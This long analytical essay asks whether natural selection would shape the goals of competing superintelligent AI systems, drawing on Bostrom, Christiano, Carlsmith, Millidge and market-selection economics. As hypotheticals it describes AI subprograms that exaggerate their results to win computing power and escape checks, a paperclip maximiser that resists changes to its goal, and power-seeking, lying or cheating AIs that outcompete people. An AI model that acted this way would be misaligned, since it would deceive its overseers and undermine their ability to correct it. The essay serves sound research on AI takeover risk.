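A ruler's orders or a treaty would be harder to enforce over interstellar distances. The nearest star beyond the Sun is about 4.2 light years away, so reporting a violation there and sending back an order to stop it would take about eight and a half years. There is also a great deal to compete for. Bostrom notes that no one has yet assigned property rights to most of the universe.

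*Burning the Cosmic Commons*, by the economist Robin Hanson, examines what competition to settle space might lead to. In reply to Yudkowsky, one reader argued that Hanson's colonisers might never evolve anything complex, but that the kind that spreads fastest would still come to dominate the frontier, even if it was very rare at the start.

Suppose stars are 10 light years apart and every ship travels at half the speed of light, so each trip takes 20 years. One lineage spends 100 years at each star before sending out new ships, while another spends 200 years making its home comfortable. After 10,000 years, the first has reached stars 833 light years away and the second has reached only 455. If the stars are evenly spread, the second lineage has only a sixth of the settled stars, even if it holds every star within its reach. Beyond that distance, every star already has an owner when the second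 lineage's ships arrive.

This advantage has limits. No one can travel faster than light, so the speeds of highly advanced colonisers might differ very little. The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of the distance, which is far slower than exponential growth, and systems may be able to defend the places they have settled. Selection would then be strong at the frontier but weak in regions already settled.

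Accurate copying could also make distance less of an obstacle to a singleton. If every ship carried an exact copy of the same enforcer, the singleton would not have to send orders to each star. The copies would have to leave with the first wave of ships, because later arrivals would find other lineages already established. They would also have to keep agreeing with one another for thousands of years while each dealt with different problems. If stars are 10 light years apart, crossing a galaxy 100,000 light years wide takes 10,000 steps, which is enough for many rounds of selection if the copies don't stay exact.

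### Selection among the parts of one system

Selection could also act within a single superintelligence, as it does within a body when cancer cells multiply at the expense of other cells. A superintelligence might run billions of programs and give more computing power to those that report good results. If programs could copy themselves and gain computing power by exaggerating their results, exaggeration would spread through the system, as it might through the agencies of a world government.

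Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen make a more ambitious claim, which they call substrate-needs convergence. They argue that an AI able to maintain itself would have to keep replacing its parts. Some variants of these parts would happen to affect their surroundings in ways that increased their own numbers, and no control system could detect and correct all such effects. In their view, the planet would slowly become suited to machines instead of people. *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, an essay that disputes Yudkowsky's account of both, also questions whether an AI's goals can stay stable and whether people can control it.

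One difficulty for this argument is that a replacement part is not usually copied from the part it replaces. A worn brake pad doesn't pass on its wear, because the factory makes the next pad from the original drawing. A superintelligence could likewise build every part from a master file and check it before use. It would only need to stop differences from accumulating, not predict everything a part might do.

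Suppose a faulty program still slips through and copies itself, and the number of copies grows by 1% an hour relative to a billion normal programs. It would take about 67 days to reach 1% of the population, and nine weekly checks would take place before then. The checks would fail only if they couldn't recognise the fault, or if the fault had also affected the programs doing the checking.

For selection to act within a superintelligence, its parts must differ in ways that they pass on, that help them multiply, and that escape correction for long enough to matter. The fact that no system can control everything is not enough to show that this would happen. Tumours show that it can happen in animals, whose cells divide and inherit mutations. A superintelligence might be able to avoid building itself from parts that reproduce. If it used programs that write their own successors, because such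 programs worked better, it would face a problem closer to the one tumours pose for the body.

### Survival without reproduction

Long-lived systems might not reproduce at all, but some would still be better than others at surviving. If 50 cautious superintelligences each had a 0.1% chance of being destroyed in any year, and 50 reckless ones each had a 1% chance, about 37 cautious systems and two or three reckless ones would remain after 300 years. The cautious share would have risen from 50% to about 94%.

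In *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, Thomas, Capp and colleagues (2026) discuss similar patterns in molecular networks, communities of microbes and tumours, where it is often unclear what counts as a parent or an offspring. They suggest describing such systems by which arrangements last. One of their examples is seed dormancy, which can disadvantage the individual but help the whole to persist. A superintelligence might similarly keep a backup that does no work for centuries and is useful only after a disaster.

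They offer this as an addition to Darwin's theory, not a rival to it. Whether persistence alone counts as natural selection is the question Godfrey-Smith raised about culling. Either way, persistence can only sort existing variants. Yudkowsky compares it to stars. We see more of the long-lived ones, but they don't pass on whatever made them last, so future stars are no better at burning. Cautious superintelligences would likewise become more common without becoming more cautious, unless they redesigned themselves.

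### A handful of systems

Frontier models are so expensive to train that only a few organisations can afford it, and the first superintelligent systems might be equally few. Chance would then matter a great deal. In a standard model named after the statistician Patrick Moran, one member of a population at a time disappears and a copy of another takes its place, with fitter members more likely to be copied. If one member has r times the fitness of the rest, its type eventually takes over a population of N with probability

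(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/rᴺ)

In a population of five, a member with no advantage has a 20% chance that its descendants will eventually take over the population. A 3% advantage raises this only to 21%, and being twice as fit as the others raises it only to 52%. In a population of 1,000, the same 3% advantage raises the chance from 0.1% to 2.9%, 29 times what it would be by luck alone.

Running more copies of a superintelligence doesn't necessarily enlarge the population that selection acts on. If a single flaw could destroy a million identical copies, they survive or disappear together. Five systems with a million such copies each therefore behave more like a population of five than one of five million. In a population that small, a few accidents, such as a failed training run or a court ruling, could decide which systems survive before small differences in fitness had much effect.

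However, the formula describes replacements that depend on luck. If five systems all survive and one steadily gains resources 3% a year faster than the others, the calculation with s applies instead, and it doesn't require a large population. Chance would matter most early on, when a single setback could eliminate a system, and less once every system had spread over many sites.

### When pressure would persist

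Selection among superintelligent systems would continue if at least two lineages kept different traits, those traits affected how fast they grew, and no ruler or agreement held the faster one back. The faster lineage would also need room to grow, either in unclaimed territory or at the other's expense. Many of the small advantages people discuss would have little effect within a human lifetime, but digital systems can copy themselves quickly. If a lineage had a 1% growth advantage each week instead of each year, its share of the population would rise from 1% to 99% in 18 years.

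How much one lineage's growth harmed another would depend on how much their niches overlapped. Bostrom observes that agents that don't share our values are dangerous if they shrink the niches in which the agents we value can live, but that many could be useful to us, as other species are. Two superintelligences might hardly compete if one ran on sunlight near Mercury and the other fused hydrogen from Neptune.

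But this separation might not last, because a superintelligence could learn to use almost any source of energy or matter. If sunlight near Mercury ran short, it could build its own reactors at Neptune. By Chesson's rule, if the two niches then overlapped by 99%, an advantage of just over 1% would let one system displace the other.

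## Whether selection can tell one goal from another

Selection acts on behaviour. An advantage of 1% could decide which of two superintelligences survives, but it may have nothing to do with their goals. Suppose two traders both try to get as rich as they can, one to build a hospital and the other to buy yachts. Until they start spending, they make the same trades, so the market can't favour either of them because of their plans for the money. If AI systems with very different final goals would also behave alike for as long as they competed, selection couldn't favour one of those goals over another, however fierce the competition. In Price's equation, the covariance between goal and fitness would be zero.

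### Why different goals lead to similar behaviour

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies unless someone deliberately counteracts them. Omohundro says a system that pursues a goal has reason to understand and improve itself and to clarify its goals, and that it will protect itself, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Bostrom has made a similar case, and the LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* also lists better reasoning and better technology among the things that would serve almost any goal. Researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence, because agents with different final goals converge on the same instrumental ones.

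The standard example is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined another AI that turns the Earth into computers to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture in mathematics. These two systems have entirely different goals, but each would begin by acquiring computers, energy and protection against anyone who might switch it off. Each would also guard its goal. If someone changed the paperclip maximiser's goal to making staples, the future would contain fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to resist the change.

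Selection can still favor some goals over others despite instrumental convergence, because agents can want the same kinds of things in very different amounts. A system whose only goal is to sort today's emails needs some electricity but has no use for a power station. Even agents that want as much as they can get may differ in their ability to get it.

### The strategy-stealing argument

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) asked whether people could compete successfully against AI systems that don't share their goals. He considered what would follow if, for any strategy such a system could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people of similar size could use an analogous one and gain about as much.

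The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark never hurts the player who has it. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any move, then pretend to be second and use that strategy. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

Suppose two AI systems are competing. One has 30 units of resources and wants paperclips, and the other has 70 and wants something else. Both adopt the best available strategy, which makes resources grow by 5% a year. After 100 years they have about 3,945 and 9,205 units, so the first still has 30% of the total. It can then make paperclips with about 130 times the resources it started with. In this argument, the systems' goals don't affect their shares.

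This argument needs at least five assumptions:

1. Every agent can find the best strategy and carry it out.
2. The agents gain something they can use for almost any purpose, such as energy or computers. Christiano calls this flexible influence.
3. They are willing to wait. If the first agent used a fifth of its growth for paperclips every year, it would grow by only 4% a year and its share would fall to 14% after a century.
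4. Size brings no advantage of its own.
5. The agents still have the same goals at the end.

If any of the first three fails for some goals more than for others, selection can favour some goals. If the fourth fails, selection favours larger agents, whether they want paperclips or hospitals. Suppose people control 99% of all resources and a hostile AI controls 1%. The people could split into 99 groups that each copy the AI's strategy, and by symmetry they should expect to end up with 99%. They could do better by acting together, so the argument protects a large agent better than a small one. An agent with 30% might lose everything to a larger rival that could build a weapon that takes at least half the world's resources.

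Wei Dai, who discussed the essay with Christiano, thought strategy stealing made more sense as something to work towards than as an assumption. He doubted, for example, that people could copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that he had meant strategy stealing as a premise for other arguments, and agreed that the project of making it true needed its own name. Nobody has shown that the assumption holds. It describes a world in which competition would be neutral between goals, and we can ask how far the real world would differ from it.

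### Whether goals and competition come apart

The fifth assumption may be the hardest to satisfy, because a system that competes for a century will probably redesign itself many times. If agents can keep their goals through these redesigns, competition no longer affects which goals last.

Decoupling could happen in two ways. One AI system might improve itself so quickly that it outpaces every rival, settle on a fixed goal and pursue it indefinitely. Or many systems might improve together, each building successors that share its goals exactly, which would make the initial mix of goals permanent. If instead competition continues and successors only roughly resemble their makers, chance and selection keep changing the mix.

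The case for the third scenario rests on the difficulty of building a successor you can trust. A paperclip maximiser that designs a cleverer system has to make sure that system also wants paperclips. An agent that is happy for any successor to have power, whatever the successor wants, can skip most of this checking, copy itself more freely and try riskier designs. Its goal therefore gives it an advantage that the paperclip maximiser can't match without risking its own goal.

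How much this matters depends on whether checking keeps causing delays. Suppose two agents start out equal, and the one that does no checking doubles its resources every ten months, with each generation of successors. The table shows the share the careful agent would have left under three patterns of one-month delays.

| Delay from checking | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
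| One month, once | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| One month at first, then half as long each time | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| One month in every generation | 32% | 2% | 0.05% |

Those who expect decoupling think the delay would shrink. A superintelligence could work out a general theory of how to pass its goals on to a successor, then reuse it. It would also have vast computing power for checking successors and good reason to check them, since a disloyal one might attack it. A paperclip maximiser would be very reluctant to build a successor that only wanted to spread, so such a system would have to come from somewhere else.

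The other side replies that alignment gets harder as the minds involved become more capable. A superintelligence could probably align a system of human ability within minutes, but it would need to align something at least as clever as itself. If it were a neural network, it might not know how its own billions of weights produced its goal. Exact copying would avoid the problem but would mean giving up improvements. Today's developers have to test each new model afresh, which fits the view that the work has to be repeated, but they lack a general theory that a superintelligence might have.

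If unchecked successors are likely to abandon paperclips, a careless paperclip maximiser will have many descendants but few that keep its goal. In the example with a delay in every generation, skipping the checks spreads the goal faster only if fewer than about 6% of unchecked successors lose it. Selection could therefore favour agents that are fairly careful with their goals but not as careful as they could be, especially at a frontier, where speed matters most. Similarly, some countries founded colonies that later broke away and became very powerful, so the parent country's language and customs spread much further than its authority.

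### The case against simple goals

Some writers go further and argue that a goal like making paperclips could never survive competition. They reject the orthogonality thesis, a term Bostrom introduced. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* defines it as the claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. The strong form adds that pursuing a strange goal intelligently involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself.

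Arbital imagines an alien who credibly offers people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. If they could reason that well about paperclips for money, a mind that valued paperclips for their own sake presumably could too.

The essay *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* objects that making useless paperclips is an overhead, and that an AI without it would get better at surviving than the others and eventually displace them. The essay compares an AI with an initial goal to a pencil balanced on its point, which may stay up for a while but never rights itself after it falls. Strategy stealing answers the point about overhead, because a patient paperclip maximiser has none until it starts making paperclips, but it doesn't show that the goal would last that long.

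*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (April 2026) argues that keeping a goal such as making paperclips would put an AI system at a competitive disadvantage. The paper accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, and that intelligence doesn't lead to human morality. But such a system would have to keep its idea of a paperclip intact while its whole understanding of the world changed, and go on treating paperclips as its final goal after learning that it had this goal only because of an accident in training. It would also have to reject changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable, while competing with systems that pursued power and intelligence directly. The paper predicts that those systems would win. On this view, which draws on the philosopher Nick Land, means gradually become ends, and intelligence is the most useful means.

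A change in concepts can disrupt a goal, and how much it does depends on how closely the goal was connected to the old belief. Scientists once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric. An AI built to collect as much caloric as possible would have had to decide what to do when it found out that no such fluid exists. A goal involving paperclips would be less of a problem, because a physicist who thinks of matter as quantum fields can still recognize a paperclip. Similarly, students don't usually change their taste in art after a course in quantum mechanics, but a loss of religious faith can change what a person wants much more.

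A paperclip maximiser also wouldn't need to consult its definition of a paperclip while building power stations. It could store the definition, check it occasionally and update it when its understanding of physics changed. If this made it grow a billionth a year more slowly than its competitors, its share of all resources would take about nine billion years to fall from 99% to 1%. Selection against the goal could be much faster if keeping it meant distrusting every new design, but this is the problem of successors again, which affects any agent that cares what its successors want.

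Learning that its goal arose by accident doesn't give an agent a reason to drop it, either. People know that evolution made them love their children because that love spread their genes, and they still love them. The paperclip maximiser would judge a proposed change of goal by how many paperclips would result, so it would see giving up paperclips as a terrible idea.

### What can exist and what is likely to win

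Several critics replied that the essay argues against a claim that isn't part of the orthogonality thesis. They said the thesis is about what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could design. It doesn't imply that every goal is equally likely to emerge from training or to survive competition, a claim one critic called trivially false.

This reply is correct about the definition, but people often use the thesis more loosely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes them for moving from the weaker claim that intelligent agents with harmful goals are possible to the much stronger claim that intelligence and goals have almost no relationship. In one informal online poll, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to mean something like the stronger claim. That claim needs evidence about how AI systems actually arise, which the alien's offer doesn't provide.

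The positive half of the argument, that selection favours agents that value intelligence, is harder to defend because thinking uses energy and time. One reader of *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* pointed out that ants are very successful without being clever, and suggested that swarms of simple, fast-copying agents might outcompete very intelligent ones. Others imagined space probes just clever enough to reach the next star, consume what they found there and move on. Defenders answered that people can destroy an ants' nest whenever they like, and that a fleet of probes with a bad strategy would lose to one with a good strategy. Both sides can be right, since extra intelligence helps where it opens up new resources or wins fights, but wastes energy and time where the remaining work is simple.

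The essay also appeals to human history, in which evolved drives for food, status and exploration, combined with intelligence, led to particle accelerators and chess clubs. This is decent evidence that goals can broaden as intelligence grows. It is weaker evidence that they all move towards intelligence, since people have also used their intelligence to build monasteries and casinos.

The essay credits Jessica Taylor with a more moderate view, that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve and values that stay fixed. On this view, what an agent wants depends partly on how well it understands the world, but it doesn't have to end up with any particular goals. This seems more plausible than either extreme, but it predicts less.

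The essay lists findings that would count against the argument. One would be that increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets through large changes in how they understand the world. Another would be that agents with rigid, narrow goals regularly beat agents that optimise for intelligence in complex environments. Researchers could test both on a small scale, for instance by giving agents different final goals and the same opportunities to invest, then recording which ones gained resources.

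The author also concedes that a simple goal might need to win only once. A paperclip maximiser that became a singleton could stop rivals from emerging before selection had time to work against it. The author replies that a singleton would still have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't foresee, all of which take intelligence. That is true, but a paperclip maximiser could also recognise this, and would keep as much intelligence as those tasks required without valuing intelligence for its own sake.

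### Two agents with one plan

Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a pure power-seeker each control half of all resources. Both understand that whoever diverts resources from growth early will fall behind, so both plan to grow as fast as possible until competition ends. As long as they follow this plan, each keeps its half, and an observer couldn't tell them apart even with a complete record of their actions.

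Selection might have distinguished between AIs with different goals earlier, before they could plan to postpone pursuing those goals. A simple system that wants paperclips starts making them straight away, and its owner replaces it or its rivals overtake it. Hendrycks's prediction that an AI obsessed with paperclips would do badly fits this stage well, but it fits much less well once the AI can foresee these consequences and put off making paperclips.

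Whether the two remain evenly matched after that depends on what the power-seeker wants. If it wants power for itself, it needs successors that remain loyal to it and has to check them as carefully as the paperclip maximiser checks its own, so it has no advantage. If it is content for any descendant to hold power, it can skip the checks and may gain an advantage, though it may also have to fight some of those descendants.

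The power-seeker would not gain by valuing intelligence for its own sake either. Such an agent might spend resources on beautiful mathematics that didn't help it grow, and this would be an overhead just like paperclips. The paperclip maximiser would think only as much as was useful, so it would outcompete the other agent if the two were otherwise alike.

The plan also assumes that competition ends. Paperclips can't defend themselves, so a paperclip maximiser that still has a neighbour must use some of its resources for guards, which must be clever enough to deal with unfamiliar threats. The guards would have to live throughout its territory, because a message from the Sun takes about four hours to reach Neptune and an attack might be over by then. Some writers find this reassuring, since even a paperclip maximiser would fill space with many separate minds adapted to local conditions. But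 those minds might be miserable or feel nothing. The maximiser would also have to keep each of them loyal to paperclips as they learned from different experiences.

How many paperclips the paperclip maximiser could ever make depends on how easy defence is. Suppose it and the power-seeker each have half the resources, and the power-seeker puts all of its half into weapons. If a defender needs a tenth of an attacker's strength, the maximiser can turn nine tenths of its half into paperclips. If a defender needs to match the attacker, the maximiser can turn almost none of its half into paperclips. Its goal would still be to make paperclips, but it would do what the power-seeker does forever.

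## Which goals would spread faster

A patient paperclip maximiser can keep its share of resources by postponing paperclips, but some goals are harder to postpone. In a July 2025 talk called *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether agents that value things like beauty, leisure and the relief of suffering would lose to agents that sacrifice all of these for power. He assumes that human workers will eventually be unable to compete with AI. People's values could still shape the future if capable AI systems worked for them, just as parents can hire a guard to protect their children without being good at fighting themselves. But Carlsmith worries that working for good values might slow those systems down.

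Competition can also leave everyone worse off, as when two countries build up weapons that neither wants. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about such cases because both sides would gain from an agreement. He is less hopeful when one side's values give it an advantage, since that side may have no reason to agree.

### Saving and spending

Suppose two agents each start with 1 unit of wealth and earn 10% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends 1% of its wealth every year on something it values, such as concerts. After a century, the first has about 13,780 units and the second about 5,040, so the first is 2.7 times as rich. After a thousand years, it is about 23,000 times as rich.

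The concert lover can avoid this by waiting. If it saves everything for a century, it can then buy 13,780 units' worth of concerts. If it spends as it goes, it buys only about 620 units' worth and has 5,040 left, or 5,660 in total. Waiting therefore gets it more of what it wants, unless it cares when the concerts take place.

An agent that wants to help people alive today can't wait a century to spend, but helping them may still cost it little if the spending doesn't grow with its wealth. Suppose it has 100 units and wants to spend 1 unit a year, for ever, looking after a fixed number of people. At 10% interest, a fund of 10 units pays for this, and the other 90 units grow as fast as a rival's. The agent always has at least 90% as much as a rival that started with the same wealth and helps nobody. Carlsmith lists the need to protect frail human bodies as a possible weakness of good values.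 Food and housing for a fixed population would be a limited cost of this kind, but defence against weapons that keep improving might not be.

Waiting may be even less of a disadvantage in a race to settle space. A probe that builds copies of itself at each star must carry an AI system, star maps and a vast technical library. An instruction to create happy lives once the race is over might add a billionth to this data. Since engines, fuel and shielding would make up most of the probe's mass, the extra data might slow it by only a trillionth. After 10 billion light years, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind a probe without the instruction.

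Because the universe is expanding, probes can only ever reach galaxies within several billion light years, so the race would end before that handicap made much difference. If space were unlimited, the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones. These figures are rough guesses. The argument also assumes that the instruction survives every round of copying, that the altruist can defend its stars once it stops racing, and that somebody wants to launch such probes.

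### Reflection and restraint

Carlsmith thinks less reflective or less cautious agents may have an advantage, even if they make mistakes by their own standards. If one agent stops growing for ten years to work out what it values while its rival grows by 10% a year, the rival ends up 2.6 times as rich. The first agent could avoid most of this loss by growing first and deciding later what to do with its wealth.

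An agent can't postpone some moral questions, though, because they are about how to grow. If the cheapest workers are computer programs that might suffer, a thoughtful agent has to decide whether to run them before it can benefit from their work, while an agent that never considers the question can start at once. One reader of the talk had a similar worry that a race to launch the first space probes could leave no time to agree on safeguards.

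Restraint is also hard to postpone. An agent that refuses to lie can't lie for a century and become honest afterwards, because it objects to the lies themselves. An agent that cares only about results might lie now to bring about a more honest world later. Some growth strategies might require tyranny or exploitation, which would rule them out for many agents.

If cheating raises an agent's growth from 10% to 10.5% a year, after a century a cheat is about 1.6 times as rich as an honest agent that started with the same wealth. But cheats can also lose business, so honest agents can reduce their handicap if they are strong enough to expose and punish cheats.

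The success of liberal democracies suggests that fairly decent societies can compete well. Carlsmith thinks this evidence is thin, because it covers only about a century and a few of the many possible ways to organise a society. An untried arrangement might be both nastier and more competitive.

### Growth for its own sake

Carlsmith worries most about rivals that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. He calls them "locusts", a word he came to regret because it suggests pests. Unlike a paperclip maximiser, which needs some metal left at the end, a locust doesn't need to save anything, so it might burn most of a new galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster.

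Over 10 billion light years, a 1% advantage in speed becomes a lead of 100 million light years. Carrying a small extra instruction barely slows an altruistic AI, but refusing to burn galaxies could leave it far behind if burning them really adds that much speed.

An altruist should burn a galaxy if doing so would win it ten that the locust would otherwise take, but not if it would win only half a galaxy's worth of resources. The locust burns the galaxy in both cases. The altruist therefore gives up only the places where it would have to burn more than they are worth to it, but the race may still destroy much of what it could have used. It could agree with a paperclip maximiser to slow down, because both need resources left at the end to achieve their goals. The locust has no reason to join them, because burning resources isn't a waste by its goals.

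The altruist also has to keep what it wins. One reader of the talk put the chance that defence is easier than attack in space at about 80%, and estimated that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value. This estimate is a guess that assumes the altruist loses everything if attack is easier and nothing if defence is easier. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about space warfare.

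Carlsmith admits that choosing the opponent that best suits his argument is a little unfair. For almost any set of values, someone could invent a rival that beats it, but real competition may never produce that rival. Competitors also may not form a single ranking. He notes that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land.

Locusts could arise gradually if agents came to value power or growth for its own sake and this gave them an advantage. Whether it did would depend on how disciplined they already were. A person who is often tempted to stop saving and enjoy their money might grow richer if they learned to love saving, but a superintelligence that already saves as much as it usefully can would gain nothing from loving it too.

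One remedy is to stop anyone from creating locusts, or to limit how fast any agent can grow, but an authority with that much control could become oppressive or prevent all change. Carlsmith compares such an authority to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him. Carlsmith still concludes that the best futures would probably require considerable limits on competition.

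### Taking risks

Agents with different goals may also accept different amounts of risk. Suppose an agent can repeatedly bet any fraction f of its wealth at even money, and wins 60% of the time. In the long run, its wealth grows per round at a rate of

0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

because a win multiplies its wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. The best stake for long-run growth is 20%.

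| Stake | Long-run growth per round | Growth of expected wealth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 2% |
| 20% | 2.0% | 4% |
| 40% | −0.2% | 8% |
| 100% | Ruin | 20% |

An agent that stakes everything each round is ruined the first time it loses, and it has a 99.4% chance of losing at least once in ten rounds. But its expected wealth after ten rounds is 6.2 times what it started with, compared with 1.5 times for an agent that stakes 20% each round. The average is high because it includes the 0.6% chance that the agent wins every round and ends up with 1,024 times its original wealth.

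Out of a thousand agents that stake everything, about six would be left after ten rounds. Together they would own about 6,200 units, more than four times as much as a thousand agents that each staked 20%. After another ten rounds, probably none would be left.

An agent that wants the highest expected number of paperclips, and thinks two million are exactly twice as good as one million, would stake everything. It would do so even if it understood the odds perfectly, because any smaller stake would mean fewer paperclips on average. So more foresight wouldn't remove this agent's handicap, though it does remove the concert lover's.

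The agent could avoid ruin by spreading its bets. If a thousand copies each stake 1 unit on a different, unrelated event, about 600 win, leaving about 1,200 units in total. If the copies share the winnings equally and repeat this, their total wealth grows by about 20% a round with hardly any risk of ruin. Selection would therefore work strongly against a system that staked everything on one war, but not against one that made thousands of small, unrelated gambles.

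### What markets select

Economists have similarly asked whether markets favour certain kinds of firm and investor. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) traces the idea to arguments from the 1950s that firms behave as if they were maximising profits because competition eliminates those that don't. Armen Alchian, one of the idea's originators, pointed out that a firm only has to be better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if nobody tries hard. By the same reasoning, a goal that would lose to locusts could do well in a world without them.

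Working for someone else's benefit can reduce a competitor's chance of survival. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) reports a result by the economists Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner about firms that maximise the expected value of the dividends they pay. Such a firm pays out everything above a certain reserve, so it is almost certain to fail eventually, when a run of losses uses up that reserve. A firm that keeps more of its earnings has a chance of surviving for ever. Similarly, an AI system that kept more for itself could outlast one that served its shareholders perfectly.

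Blume and Easley found that a trader will eventually own everything if it saves at the highest rate and divides its money among possible outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities, unless another trader does equally well. In the 60% bet, this means putting 60% of the money on winning and 40% on losing, which at even money is equivalent to staking 20% on winning and keeping the rest.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, go further. In complete markets, where traders can bet on or insure against every possible event, they show that a trader's survival depends entirely on its patience and its beliefs. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, combine the two in a survival index:

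s = ln β − Σ p × ln(p/q)

Here β is the trader's discount factor, the value it puts on consumption next year relative to consumption this year. For each possible event, p is the true probability and q is the probability the trader assigns to it. The sum is zero if the trader's beliefs are correct and grows as they become less accurate. A trader with a lower index than another trader eventually loses practically everything.

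Suppose an event happens in 60% of years. One trader knows this and has a β of 0.95. Another thinks the chance is 50% but is more patient, with a β of 0.98. The second trader's mistake lowers its index by 0.020 and its discounting lowers it by another 0.020, for a total of −0.040. The first trader's index is −0.051. The patient trader wins despite being wrong, though it would lose if the two were equally patient.

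The formula doesn't include what the traders want to buy. Two traders who are equally patient and well informed therefore have the same prospects, whatever they are saving for. Traders in such a market profit from reflecting on facts, because it improves their beliefs, but not from reflecting on which goals are worth having.

The traders' attitudes to risk don't appear either, but the theorem doesn't show that the all-in bettor would survive. The proof excludes that bettor by assuming that a trader with almost nothing would give up nearly anything for a little more, which means no trader stakes everything on an event that might not happen.

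Two other assumptions could fail in a world of competing AI systems. One is that total wealth has an upper limit. Blume and Easley note that their conclusions may not hold if the economy grows too quickly. The other is that markets are complete, meaning that traders can bet on or insure against any outcome. No one can buy insurance against losing a war with a superintelligence, for example. When some bets are unavailable, attitudes to risk can affect survival, and traders with mistaken beliefs can outlast those with accurate ones. For example, if optimists push up the price of an asset, well-informed traders may see it as a poor investment and spend more of their money, so their share of wealth shrinks. The economist Tarek Coury finds that incomplete markets select for a range of beliefs, some of which never approach the truth, however patient the traders are.

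These models also differ from biological evolution in that a trader with a winning habit becomes rich without having any descendants. Blume and Easley stress that markets move wealth from some decision-makers to others, and that nothing in their models clearly corresponds to genes.

### Can competition produce good values?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more optimistic about what competition does to values. In a keynote in San Diego in December 2025, he argued that since human values came out of fierce competition, more competition won't necessarily destroy them. He said his views had moved towards expecting AI systems to cooperate.

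Plankton in the open ocean compete for the same few resources, yet no single species has replaced all the others. Every organism has a limited supply of energy, so it can't be best at everything, and each new species creates opportunities for others. A type that becomes common also attracts more enemies. If 90% of companies used the same AI system, criminals would gain most by learning to attack that one, and rare systems would be safer. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because a type's fitness depends on how common it is.

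Millidge then argues that competition creates cooperation, because a group whose members work together can beat individuals who fight one another. On his account, affection keeps allies together and anger makes people punish cheats. Even envy is useful, because it makes people resist anyone who is becoming too powerful. Cultures later turned these feelings into ideas such as duty and justice. AI systems might reach similar ideas for similar reasons, just as different animals evolved cooperation separately.

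AI systems might cooperate better than people do. An Egyptian pharaoh couldn't be sure that a general he sent to conquer a province would stay loyal, but an AI system could send a copy of itself. AI systems might also share thoughts directly, remember every broken promise and inspect each other's code. Millidge imagines them joining to form much larger minds, as single cells once joined to form animals. He expects such a mind to have broadly appealing values, because a system that cares about staples wouldn't join one that cares only about paperclips. One reader replied that the staples system might join if the merged mind gave staples a small weight. A merger would therefore need only a bargain that each member preferred to staying outside, even if not everyone found the merged mind's values appealing.

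### Whose values would survive

Millidge's argument for variety depends heavily on distinct niches, which general AI systems may not have. Even if many kinds of system survived, they might not have different goals. Thousands of specialist systems in mining, law and chip design could all be working towards the same goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Frequency-dependent selection doesn't protect any particular set of values either, just as the variety of plankton doesn't save any one species from extinction.

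Millidge's argument for cooperation depends just as heavily on repeated dealings between agents of roughly equal power, both of which he lists among the conditions for cooperative values to evolve. The agents must also have something to gain from one another, be able to communicate, remember who cheated, and have limited computing power. People follow simple rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't work out every occasion on which stealing would benefit them. A superintelligence might be able to, and could then cooperate without having anything people would call values.

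One reader of the talk gave the example of learning to ask his parents for lifts as a boy, a habit he dropped almost as soon as it stopped being useful. An AI system that cooperated only because it was useful could abandon its allies just as quickly, whereas a real friend would not. If AI systems could read one another's minds, they might prefer partners that truly cared about them, because those partners would stay loyal even when betrayal became advantageous. Real loyalty could then spread, but it would be toward other AI systems.

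People would not meet the condition of equal power, and in time they might have little to trade. Another reader compared AI systems to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements, and said that a world of only corporations would be dead.

So competition might preserve the values that make an agent a good partner, such as keeping promises, punishing cheats and being curious about new opportunities. It offers much less protection to leisure, or to care for those who can't repay it. Carlsmith considers whether a world of locusts might still contain something good. Locusts would have to be very intelligent to build spaceships and solve new problems, and perhaps any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious. If so, that world would be full of conscious minds, but they might not enjoy their lives.

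Millidge says he has no good answer to what people should do. He suggests giving as many AI systems as possible values that overlap with ours, so that they can band together against the occasional paperclip maximiser. He also wants to connect human brains to computers so that people can take part in an AI society. The first proposal relies more on people giving the first systems good values than on competition producing them. It would work only if caring about people didn't slow those systems down too much.

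### Would a caring superintelligence win?

The essay *Make Superintelligence Loving* proposes that caring could be an advantage. It accepts that a superintelligence will come to serve its own interests, and that any sense of self that harms its survival will lose to one better suited to surviving. But over centuries or longer, a system that identifies with all life might win. If a disaster destroyed every digital mind, living things could carry on, as small mammals did after the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. The essay therefore recommends encouraging early superintelligent systems to think about the very long term.

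This shows why a system that already cared about life would want living things to survive, but not why selection would favour such a system. The success of mammals did not spread the dinosaurs' genes. Caring for people would help a superintelligence spread only if those people helped it, for example by restarting it after a disaster.

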